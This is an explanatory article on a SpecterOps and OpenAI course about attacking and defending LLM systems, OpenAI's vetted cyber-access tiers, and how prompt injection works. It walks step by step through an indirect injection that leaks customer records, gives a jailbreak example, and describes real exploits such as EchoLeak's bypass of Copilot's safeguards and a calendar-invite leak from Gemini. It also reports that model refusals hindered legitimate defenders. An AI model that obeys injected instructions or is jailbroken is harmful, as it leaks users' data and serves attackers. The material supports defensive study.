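# The SpecterOps and OpenAI course on attacking and defending AI systems

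## What is the course, and what does it teach?

*Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft* is a training course on the security of AI systems. SpecterOps, a security firm in Alexandria, Virginia, built it in partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and introduced it in autumn 2026. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that ChatGPT runs on. Tradecraft, a term security people borrowed from espionage, means an attacker's working methods. The course is for security practitioners, who test, monitor and defend computer systems. It covers how LLM systems work, how attackers exploit them and how defenders can use AI themselves.

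The course is on demand and self-paced, with eight hours of content and a set of hands-on labs, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, a news item for the trade site IT Brief New Zealand. Students get 30 days of access to the material. They also get a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing, running and examining code, and the use of OpenAI's latest models. Lagonsin quotes one person from each company and nobody who has taken the course, so the public description of its content comes essentially from the companies themselves.

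OpenAI seems to have contributed mostly the technology. Wunan Li, who works on cyber partnerships at OpenAI, told Lagonsin that SpecterOps' AI threat researchers built the course using OpenAI's models, and didn't mention any OpenAI staff helping to build it. The launch is part of the Daybreak Defense Network, a group of companies that build security products and services on OpenAI's models.

SpecterOps is best known for BloodHound, a tool that maps attack paths. An attack path is a chain of permissions and trust relationships that leads from an attacker's first foothold to something valuable. For example, a help-desk account may have the right to reset an administrator's password, and that administrator may have the right to open the payroll server. Neither permission looks alarming alone, but together they let anyone who steals the help-desk password read the payroll.

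In June 2026, SpecterOps (2026) advertised a joint AI training workshop with OpenAI for Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. On 21 July, the firm named LLM Tradecraft as the next course it would release. SpecterOps' conference programme, *KENNEL CLUB*, then listed a new "AI Training" workshop on 5 and 6 August, taught by Will Schroeder and Lee Chagolla-Christensen. The workshop looks like a forerunner of the course, although the programme describes it in one line and does not link the two.

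Schroeder (2026) also introduced the finished course, in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*, posted on the SpecterOps blog on 30 September. Lagonsin reported the launch about two weeks later, on 15 October, so the September date is the better one for the course's introduction. Schroeder is a principal security researcher who specialises in machine learning and offensive development (writing attack tools), and is a co-author of BloodHound, according to the SpecterOps staff profile *Will Schroeder*. The course launch is easy to confuse with a later press release, in which SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined the OpenAI Partner Network. That release concerns services for enterprise customers.

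### The basic terms

Seven terms come up throughout the subject. The example of a small company that gives its staff an AI assistant for customer email can illustrate all of them.

A large language model is trained on text and generates its output one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model produces a likely next token based on the text so far, adds it to that text and repeats. A phone keyboard does something similar on a tiny scale when it suggests "you" after "thank". The email assistant writes a whole reply to a customer's complaint this way.

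The context window is all the text the model can use to produce its next output. When the assistant drafts a reply, the window holds the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email. Anything outside the window, such as last month's phone call with the customer, doesn't affect the draft unless a person or program adds it.

An agent is an LLM placed in a program that lets it call tools, read the results and continue over many steps. An assistant that only drafts text becomes an agent when it can also look up an order in the sales database, issue a refund and send the reply. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), an article on OpenAI's automated attack-testing model, explains that agents can work with files, websites, other people's code and other agents. Nikhil Kandpal, a research scientist at OpenAI, told the magazine that as such uses spread, attackers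 have more places to attack and a successful attack does more damage.

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that an application's model treats as instructions. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize an inbox, and a customer's email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the ten most recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the attack has worked, and the employee may never know. Security people call this indirect injection because the text arrives inside an email, document, web page or tool result. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application.

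A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its training or its provider's safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, someone asks the assistant for a convincing fake bank email and is refused, then gets it by asking for the same email as a prop in a short story. This defeats a rule about what the model may produce for anyone. The invoice attack can overlap with a jailbreak, but it needs no forbidden content, since forwarding invoices is an ordinary task and the problem is that a stranger ordered it.

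Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an attacker would. The email company might hire testers to send its assistant malicious messages for a week and report which ones worked. Authorisation separates this from crime. Robby Winchester, who heads services at SpecterOps, said in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026), a podcast recorded at Black Hat, that his testers would be breaking the law if they did the same things a week after the agreed period.

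A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, where they could get in and what they could then reach. A householder makes a rough one before a holiday when considering whether a burglar could get in through the back window and take the jewellery. A threat model for the email assistant would first list the customer records and the power to issue refunds as things to protect. Potential attackers would include anyone who can email the company, a much larger group than the people who can log in to its systems.

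### The three areas of the syllabus

Lagonsin divides the course into three areas: building and assessing LLM and agentic systems, attacking them, and using AI in defensive work.

The course begins with building and assessing AI systems. Students learn how these systems fit together, what their limits are and how their design affects security. A tester who has never built an agent can still send it hostile text, but will struggle to explain why an attack worked or which part of the design the owner should change.

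The Black Hat conversation suggests what assessing a system involves, although neither speaker was describing the course. Winchester advised companies to start by treating an AI tool like any other application and asking why they are deploying it, what access it needs, who should be able to use it, and which accounts it acts through. Many of the failures he had in mind come from excessive permissions, not the model. In the email example, an assistant that can only draft refunds for a person to approve carries much less risk than one that can pay them out.

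Clint Gibler, who leads cyber work at OpenAI, added examples from Codex. In full-access mode, the agent can act without asking the user. In auto mode, a second model checks whether the agent's actions and tool calls are dangerous, and a company can supply a policy that lists what it considers safe in its own environment. Someone assessing a Codex deployment would want to know which mode staff use and what the policy allows.

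The adversarial area covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and weaknesses in AI infrastructure. Infrastructure gets the least publicity of the three but is a broad category, as Winchester's questions at Black Hat show. He asked whether a company gets its models from a controlled place and, if it builds its own, whether it evaluates them. Many companies also connect a model to a store of internal documents, and the application fetches relevant passages and puts them in the context window (retrieval-augmented generation). Winchester asked whether that store is under control or whether anyone can edit it. He also pointed to the simplest case, in which an attacker takes over a company's ChatGPT account and gains whatever access the company has given it. That attack could begin with a stolen password and involve no specially worded prompt.

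In the defensive area, practitioners use AI as a tool. Lagonsin lists threat modelling, security testing and AI-assisted reverse engineering with OpenAI models. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders reverse engineer malicious software to find out what it steals and how it hides. SpecterOps wrote in June that GhostWorks, its AI research lab, uses OpenAI's models to automate the reverse engineering of attackers' tools.

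The phrase "AI red teaming" blurs the adversarial and defensive areas because it can mean either using AI to attack an ordinary network or attacking an AI system by any means available. Winchester separated the two at Black Hat but argued that practitioners need both views, because a company that adopts AI gains both a capability and new weaknesses. The syllabus follows the same reasoning.

The course also covers more than its publicity suggests. The summary line on Lagonsin's article mentions eight hours of training on prompt injection and jailbreaks, and SpecterOps used a banner on its website to invite visitors to learn how attackers exploit AI systems. Both describe only the adversarial area, and the summary line omits the infrastructure part of that area. The description attached to Schroeder's post is closer to the syllabus, as it mentions building, evaluating, attacking and defending.

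Covering this much in eight hours limits the depth. An even split would leave well under three hours for each area, including labs, though Lagonsin gives no breakdown by module and the real proportions could be quite different. A day is enough to learn about prompt injection and carry out a successful attack, but probably not to become a competent tester of agents. Andrew Chiles, SpecterOps' vice president of tradecraft, made a similarly modest claim, telling Lagonsin that the course gives practitioners a "foundation" for evaluating these systems critically.

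### Why its makers teach attack methods

Chiles said employers increasingly ask security staff to work with LLMs and agents, but people can use these tools every day without knowing how they fail or how an attacker would approach them. He believes this gap creates blind spots, and the course is meant to close it through hands-on work. Li of OpenAI similarly said that practical experience is essential to understanding how to apply AI in cybersecurity, and that the course should help practitioners manage company systems that keep changing.

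This approach reflects an older conviction at SpecterOps that defenders learn best by handling real attack techniques. Co-founder Jason Frank (2026) supports it with the firm's history in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*. He recalls that many of the people who built SpecterOps came from a community that studied attacks using PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language for administering Windows. Their tool PowerView showed how an intruder could find privileged users and move through Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many company networks. Because they published the work, defenders could reproduce the techniques, test their controls and write detections. PowerView's functions later went into the first data collector for BloodHound, which let defenders see the same paths that intruders used.

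The history is a fair argument for hands-on teaching, but training was not the only reason defenders' position improved. Windows also gained better logging and a scanning interface that exposed malicious scripts, as Frank mentions. He leaves out the drawback that attackers could read the same publications. He does say that wider access to advanced AI requires authorisation, safeguards and accountable use, and he lists training among the ways SpecterOps means to share what it learns from working with OpenAI's models.

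### The Tradecraft Academy

LLM Tradecraft is part of the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy. SpecterOps had long offered live classes, in person and online, taught by instructors who also run attack exercises for clients. In *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy*, Chiles (2026) announced the Academy on 21 July as a platform for on-demand courses. He wrote that in-depth live courses take a long time to design, and that not every technique or lesson from a new technology needs a week in a classroom. A shorter format would let the firm teach what its consultants had learned while it was still current. That reasoning suits LLM security well because the products change within months.

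The Academy opened with three free courses:

- *BloodHound Basics*, by Jean-Damien Douillard, takes a beginner from installing BloodHound to collecting data, querying the resulting graph and interpreting its findings.
- *Software Supply Chain Security for Red Teamers*, by Kieran Croucher and Andrew Luke, deals with attacks that reach a target through the software it gets from others. It combines case studies and defensive frameworks with labs.
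- *Kubernetes for Red Teamers*, by Alex Rodriguez, Hector Riestra and Hunter Orrantia, follows an attacker through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Students keep a working lab environment when they finish.

The three free courses each cover a specific technology or type of attack. LLM Tradecraft covers a broader subject and comes with time-limited access to a commercial product. SpecterOps's website menu lists all four courses under on-demand training, but the free ones link to the Academy's own platform, while LLM Tradecraft links to a page on the company's main site.

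LLM Tradecraft also has calendar dates, which is unusual for an on-demand course. In late November 2026, SpecterOps listed it twice among upcoming training events, for 16 November to 15 December and for 1 to 31 December. The first run lasts 30 days and the second 31, so these are probably the periods when a group of students has access to the material, but the listing does not label them and they could be enrolment windows. The next entry in the calendar, the live course *Red Team Operations*, ran for four days, from 7 to 10 December, which suggests how much more time the firm allows for a subject it teaches in depth.

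### What remains unclear

Neither Lagonsin nor SpecterOps' training calendar gives a price for the course. In July, Chiles announced three free courses and named LLM Tradecraft as the next one, but did not promise that it would also be free. The bundled Codex access is some reason to expect a charge, though OpenAI could be covering that cost as part of the partnership.

Lagonsin also mentions no prerequisites, exam or certificate, and gives no enrolment numbers. The prerequisites may matter most to an employer, because a course that includes reverse engineering could require years of experience or none. The term "security practitioners" covers both analysts who read alerts and specialists who take malware apart.

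Lagonsin does not say how much use the 30 days of Codex access include or when they begin, and it is unclear which models students can use. At Black Hat, Gibler explained that OpenAI's mainline models will help look for vulnerabilities but may refuse to exploit them, and that proving a weakness is exploitable can require a more specialised cyber model, which OpenAI reserves for users it trusts. "Latest models" could mean either kind, and which kind students get determines how far they can take an attack in the security-testing labs.

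## Why did OpenAI and SpecterOps work on it together?

OpenAI and SpecterOps had been working together for at least 18 months when the course came out. OpenAI first brought in SpecterOps to attack OpenAI's systems. It later gave the firm access to models that ordinary customers can't use, and then made it one of the companies that bring those models to other organisations. At the launch, Li and Chiles spoke mainly about what practitioners need, so the earlier announcements are a better guide to what each company wanted from the other.

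### What SpecterOps brings

In a large company, the attack paths that BloodHound maps often cross several products, because each product has its own accounts and administrators. SpecterOps (2026) gave some typical ingredients in April: permissions in GitHub, where developers store code; in Okta, which logs employees in to other applications; and in Jamf, which manages company laptops. A path through all three could look like this:

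1. An attacker tricks a developer into giving up a password. The developer's GitHub account can read the secret keys that the company's automated build system uses.
2. One of those keys opens an administrator account on Jamf, which can run commands on every laptop it manages.
3. The attacker runs a command on the laptop of an IT administrator who is already logged in to Okta, and uses that open session to enter the payroll system.

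None of these steps requires a software flaw. BloodHound combines the permissions from each product in one map, where a defender can see that the developer's account is three steps from payroll. Moving the Jamf key out of the build system would break the path, even if nobody noticed the stolen password.

Deciding which attack paths to close first is now harder than finding them. Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, wrote in June that a large company may have billions of paths and that defenders struggle to prioritize them. An attacker may avoid the shortest path because it runs through a closely watched server, so a program that only counts steps can rank the wrong paths first.

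Atkinson wanted to use OpenAI's models to rank paths as an attacker would and to suggest the change that removes each one. He also wanted BloodHound to find important systems that should be grouped together but no longer are. For example, a company should keep the systems that handle payment cards in one protected area, but mergers and migrations often scatter them across the network. Both ideas were still plans in June, and Atkinson reported no results.

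### Why ordinary models refuse some defenders

In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, its announcement of 5 February 2026, OpenAI explained that it is hard to judge a request by its wording. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone who has stolen the code and plans an attack. The company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. It acknowledged that such restrictions had also hindered legitimate work.

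In CyberWire's recording from Black Hat, Gibler described security tasks as a spectrum. Finding and fixing vulnerabilities is at one end, and OpenAI wants to help as many defenders as possible with it. Writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, is at the other end and helps attackers much more. But defenders need exploits too. Gibler gave the example of a company whose scanners report 10,000 possible vulnerabilities. If its testers can use exploits to prove that some of them let an attacker in, the company knows what to fix first.

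Accounts differ on how much the standard safeguards block. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes filters that stop most cybersecurity prompts. OpenAI's help pages list threat modelling, secure code review and patching as suitable work for models with those safeguards. OpenAI's list is more specific, and it suggests that the most routine defensive work is usually possible. But malware analysis and incident response, which are also everyday work for defenders, are listed only under the company's special access.

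OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which it checks who is asking and relaxes some safeguards for approved people. Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that OpenAI was putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI argued that it should do this quickly so that defenders would get good tools first, since other providers would soon offer capable models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run without a provider's checks.

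Checking users' identities is a poor guide to their intentions. A passport can confirm that an applicant is a real person, but not that they have permission to test a particular bank. A thief could also take over an honest user's account. OpenAI's other checks deal with parts of this problem.

### How OpenAI checks users

Individual applicants go through a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona, an identity verification company, handles the process for OpenAI. OpenAI also considers signals such as the security of the applicant's device.

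Before the identity check, applicants must protect their accounts with a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret login credential. Because the credential never leaves the device, it is harder to steal through a phishing email than a password is. Enrolment also turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message. Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for existing members, but OpenAI's help pages later gave 1 October, so the company seems to have allowed an extra month.

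Users must also agree to OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which allows them to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and only to the extent the owner has authorised. OpenAI usually can't confirm this permission from a prompt, so the check depends heavily on the user's word and on later monitoring.

Monitoring works only if OpenAI can see how people use its models. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. The company may limit this for its more permissive models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The concern is greatest when someone reaches a model through another company's platform, because OpenAI then knows less about the user and the purpose.

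Since August 2026, OpenAI has offered two levels of special access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is its wider programme for security work, and OpenAI now uses one part of it, Trusted Access for Cyber, to decide who gets which models. The table is based on OpenAI's help pages as of late 2026.

| Access | Models | Typical work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with ordinary safeguards | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching | No special approval needed |
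| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol; ordinary safeguards on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | Malware analysis, vulnerability triage, incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | Specialised cyber models, plus fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations only |

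OpenAI supervises Red users closely because the specialised models are much more useful to an attacker than the general one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of complex hacking requests, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both from people misusing them and from the models' own behaviour.

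### How the partnership grew

In March 2025, OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* that SpecterOps was running simulated attacks against OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The tests were continuous, so they could cover changes that a yearly exercise would miss. The two companies were also working on "advanced skills training" to improve OpenAI's models. That phrase refers to training the models, though it is easy to mistake for an early version of the course.

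SpecterOps also gained experience measuring AI attackers. In *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026), the firm said it had helped build The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the network to measure how far a model can get in an attack.

SpecterOps joined Trusted Access for Cyber in April 2026. It described itself as part of the "inaugural" group, alongside Nvidia, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. The programme had begun in February, so "inaugural" here means the first group of named organisations, announced on 16 April. Atkinson said the firm was selected for its experience of real attacks, including its work for OpenAI, and for BloodHound. SpecterOps wanted to study what a model would do after breaking into a system, as it moved from one account to the next,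 whereas many security tools look for the flaw that lets an intruder in.

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. On 22 June it added the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which included SpecterOps. SpecterOps researchers already had access to OpenAI's models, and the programme let the firm bring the models' capabilities to its customers. SpecterOps also said it was helping OpenAI write standards for preventing abuse when companies build AI into security products.

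The joint Black Hat workshop followed in August at SpecterOps' conference venue. People from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also spoke there, and Gibler and Winchester held their panel there. The two companies were already teaching and appearing in public together about eight weeks before the course came out.

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and named 16 partners in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). SpecterOps was one of nine security and services firms on the list, alongside much larger companies such as IBM and Accenture. The other seven partners were technology companies, including Cisco and Cloudflare. Partners could apply for either tier, depending on their work.

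Later that month, SpecterOps and more than 150 other organisations signed OpenAI's call for collective cyber defence. Frank said SpecterOps signed because the weaknesses that AI will exploit already exist, more defenders need advanced AI, and no organisation can respond alone. He also suggested that company boards track how many dangerous paths to important assets their security teams have removed. This is a sensible measure, and SpecterOps's own product, BloodHound, is well suited to providing it.

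In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. It gave priority to organisations with small security budgets, such as water systems, local governments and community banks. The training includes a pilot that combines access to the models with guided instruction, run with an American information-sharing centre for state and local governments. OpenAI did not mention SpecterOps or the course in that announcement. The course appeared four weeks later and fits the same aim, but there is no public evidence that the $1 billion pays for it.

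Most recently, on 5 November, SpecterOps joined the OpenAI Partner Network to offer Daybreak Red capabilities to large companies. OpenAI launched this general business programme in June to help other companies build, sell and deliver products based on its technology, as Millares explained in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*. SpecterOps already belonged to the more specialised Daybreak Defense Network.

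### What each company gains

Working with SpecterOps helps OpenAI reach customers who may be unable or unwilling to run a specialised cyber model themselves. A consultant who already knows a bank's network can use the model there and explain which findings matter. The customer never gets direct access to the model, as Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) emphasises. This helps OpenAI limit how many people can use its most dangerous capabilities while still earning money from them. However, the protection varies between projects because partners and customers set the boundaries of each one, and no fixed set of safeguards applies to all of them.

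The course also benefits OpenAI by training people to use Codex. A student who spends 30 days doing security work in Codex will know it better than a rival product, and may ask an employer to buy it. SpecterOps hosts another short course with a similar effect, *Operationalizing Codex for Malware Triage*, which teaches defenders to use Codex as more than a coding assistant. Neither company presents the training as marketing, but free software trials have long attracted customers in the same way.

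SpecterOps benefits most directly from access to models that refuse fewer requests. Its testers imitate criminals, so a model that won't discuss exploits is of limited use to them. Partners can also get help from OpenAI's engineers when they build and test new services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. SpecterOps sells AI red teaming, AI security assessments and simulated networks for testing models. People who take the course may later hire the firm for that work or recommend it to their employers.

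Access to the models doesn't set SpecterOps apart for long. TrustedSec, which also sells red teaming and penetration testing, joined the Daybreak Defense Network on 8 October and planned to use both Blue and Red, subject to approval. When competitors can use the same models, a firm has to compete on its people, tools and reputation, and a course that shows what its researchers know is a good way to do that.

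Both companies also give public-interest reasons. OpenAI argues that AI-assisted attacks will soon become more common, and that defenders have a short time to find and fix weaknesses first. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It has also supported repairs to open-source software, which many companies use but small teams often maintain. By OpenAI's count in *Daybreak*, maintainers had accepted 458 of the resulting fixes.

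SpecterOps explains its involvement by pointing to its record of sharing knowledge. Frank recalls that when the firm retired its PowerShell course, it released the materials for free. Winchester argued at Black Hat that it is much better for authorised testers to discover what a less restricted model can do than for everyone to find out after an attack.

These reasons are credible, and they don't conflict with the commercial ones. A water utility with no security budget could benefit a great deal from subsidised access, and OpenAI would gain a user. The $1 billion subsidy probably costs OpenAI less than that amount, because much of it is credit for the company's own products. OpenAI hopes recipients will use the credit within six months. If the subsidy then ends, organisations that have built their defences around Daybreak will have to pay or change their methods.

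The partnership also creates a conflict of interest for the course. SpecterOps teaches students to find weaknesses in AI systems while depending on OpenAI for models and working for it as a tester. This gives SpecterOps some reason to be less critical of OpenAI's products. It also has a reason not to be, since clients pay it to find faults and would lose confidence in it if it overlooked them. A useful test would be whether the labs include successful attacks on OpenAI's models, but Lagonsin does not say which models students attack.

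### Do students get Daybreak Red?

Lagonsin's mention of "latest models" leaves open whether the class gets access to Red, but OpenAI's rules make it unlikely. Only approved businesses can apply for Red, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. An organisation with Red access may not extend it to customers or other outsiders, so SpecterOps couldn't share its own access with a class.

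OpenAI could still make a special arrangement for the course, since it writes the rules and is a partner in the training. Neither Lagonsin nor OpenAI's help pages mention one. Students whose employers already have Red could use it at work, but that access would come from the employer rather than the course.

Daybreak Blue is more realistic because individuals can apply for it. In April, Help Net Security listed security education among the approved uses of Trusted Access. But a student would need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware key, and might wait for approval while the 30 days of Codex access ran out. Blue also keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a student who wanted fewer refusals would have to switch to an older model.

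Codex has a Daybreak plugin with a feature called "Daybreak Red Team", which supports authorised security assessments, according to another version of OpenAI's help pages. The plugin is separate from the Blue and Red tiers, so a student who finds that feature in Codex does not necessarily have access to the Daybreak Red tier.

The difference matters more for labs on writing exploits than for labs on prompt injection. A student can practise prompt injection against a deliberately weak email assistant without a specialised cyber model, because the attack is often a few sentences of ordinary text. If students have only standard access, SpecterOps would have to design the exploit labs around the model's refusals or leave out the exploit-writing step.

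## How do prompt injection and jailbreaks work?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are possible because a language model receives its instructions and everything else as one text. For example, an agent that handles a company's support mailbox reads incoming emails, looks up customer records and sends replies. When a customer writes that a parcel hasn't arrived, the agent finds the order and replies with a delivery date. An attacker who wants customer data needs the agent to use the same three abilities.

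### How an application builds the model's input

An ordinary program, not the model, fetches the emails from the mailbox and builds a text for the model. That text usually has five parts, and different people can write them.

| Part of the input | In the support agent | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as a rule against promising refunds | The developer |
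| User message | A request to answer the morning's emails | An employee |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from the returns policy that match the email | Anyone who can edit the document store |
| Memory | A note from last week that a customer prefers phone calls | The agent, drawing on what it read then |
| Tool results | The email itself, and later the customer's record | Anyone who can email the company or fill in its customer form |

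The developer fully controls only the system prompt. The email comes from a stranger, and the memory may contain text a stranger wrote earlier.

The input also lists the tools the agent may use and the details each one needs. To look up an order, the model writes structured text that names the lookup tool and gives the customer's number. The program recognises the format, runs the lookup through the agent's own account and adds the record to the text. The model then continues, perhaps with a second tool call that sends the reply.

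The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, so anyone who can influence the text may be able to influence the actions. The program can check that a tool call has the right format, but nothing in the call shows whether the instruction came from the employee or the email. The program normally sends the earlier text again at each step, so an email the agent read at the start can still affect a tool call ten steps later.

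### Why role markers don't enforce a boundary

The program puts markers in the text to show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace these markers to a formatting trick. An early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?", since one question often follows another. Developers found that adding the labels "User" and "Assistant" made the model answer instead. Later models have formal markers that users can't normally type.

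Providers have since begun using the markers for security. They train models to rank the roles, so that the models follow the system prompt over the user and treat tool results as information rather than instructions. In the support agent, the model should use the facts in a customer's email without obeying any commands in it.

Training makes this more likely but can't guarantee it. SpecterOps' *A Gentle Crash Course to LLMs* (2025) describes a model's output as a guess about what should come next. The role marker and the wording of the email are two of many influences on that guess. No separate mechanism stops text marked as a tool result from affecting the next tool call, and the email has to affect that call for the agent to look up the right order.

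Ye and colleagues tested how much role markers matter inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then used it on a conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning. With the correct markers, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the reasoning passages were the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed the marker.

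In a second test, closer to the support mailbox example, the researchers took messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool results. Across four models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like a user's message, and 70% when it scored the command as most like one.

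These results support the idea that models often fail to recognise who is speaking, rather than recognising the speaker and disobeying the ranking. However, the classifier needs access to a model's internals, and Ye and colleagues used it only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may separate the roles better.

### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for attacks on applications that combine their own instructions with untrusted text. He named it after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases that programs query using the language SQL.

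Suppose an employee types a surname into a search box to find a customer. A carelessly written program pastes the surname into an SQL command and sends it to the database. An attacker can then type a surname followed by further commands, and the database may run them all.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the slot as a value to search for. If an attacker types commands there, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

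A prompt has no such slot. Developers can put the customer's email between markers and tell the model to treat it as data, but the model still processes the markers, the instruction and the email in the same way. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he writes that many people with web security experience assume the two attacks work the same way and expect a similar fix.

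David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. Ye and colleagues agree that current models don't separate the roles properly, but they are less pessimistic and leave open whether training or a new design could fix this.

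The support agent can have one problem without the other. Its lookup tool can use parameterised queries, which protect the database from malicious commands. But if an attacker gets the model to look up the wrong customer, the tool receives a valid request and returns that customer's record.

### From a malicious email to a data leak

An attack on the support mailbox is indirect injection, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the company. The attack could go like this:

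1. The attacker sends an email that looks like a complaint about an order. It also asks for other customers' details, as if they were needed to resolve the complaint. For this to work, the agent has to read something that strangers can write, and a support mailbox exists for exactly that purpose.
2. The program puts the email in the model's context window. The email must first get past any filters. If the agent answers every message, the attacker can then just wait. If it searches the mailbox only when an employee asks a question, the attacker has to guess what employees will ask about.
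3. The model treats the request as part of its job. This depends on the model and the wording, and it may fail many times, but another email costs the attacker almost nothing.
4. The model writes a tool call that asks for the records, and the program runs it. The agent's account must have permission to read the records of customers other than the sender.
5. The program adds the records to the context window. The lookup tool must return something worth stealing, such as names and addresses instead of a delivery date.
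6. The model writes a reply that contains the records, and the program sends it. The email tool must be able to send this data outside the company without a person's approval.

The company can limit the damage even when the model follows the instructions in the email. If the agent could read only the records of the customer who wrote in, a successful injection would reveal little. Restricting the agent to replying only to the sender would not help at the last step, because the sender is the attacker.

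The most important of these conditions are access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post about an attack on a Microsoft assistant. Many useful agents have all three, which is why the problem is so common.

Developers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave a system. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes one that didn't use email. Researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant about the day's meetings, it wrote a summary of the private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings,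 the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different weakness, according to *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026). The agent could email its own user without approval, and the message could include images from outside websites. When the user opened it, the email program requested those images, and the requests could carry data to an attacker even though the message stayed in the user's inbox.

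### Three attacks on commercial products

Security researchers have carried out much the same attack on some of the most widely used AI assistants. In January 2025, Aim Labs reported an attack called EchoLeak to Microsoft. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a worker's email, files and chat history to answer questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email could make Copilot leak what it found. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on a link.

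Copilot then put the stolen data into the web address of an image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker. The attack had to get past four safeguards:

- Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections, but the email never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human recipient.
- Copilot removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but it missed some ways of formatting them.
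- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could forward a request to an outside server.
- Copilot normally cites the emails it uses, which might have alerted the victim, but the attacker's email told it not to.

EchoLeak could reach anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history and files Copilot had fetched. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 2025 and confirmed that the flaw had not affected any customers. Ravia argues that public safeguards don't stop this kind of attack and that his team's product does. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the failures he describes are specific and Microsoft had to fix them.

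ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, followed in January 2026. It could take data from services that users had connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware had reported the attack to OpenAI in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

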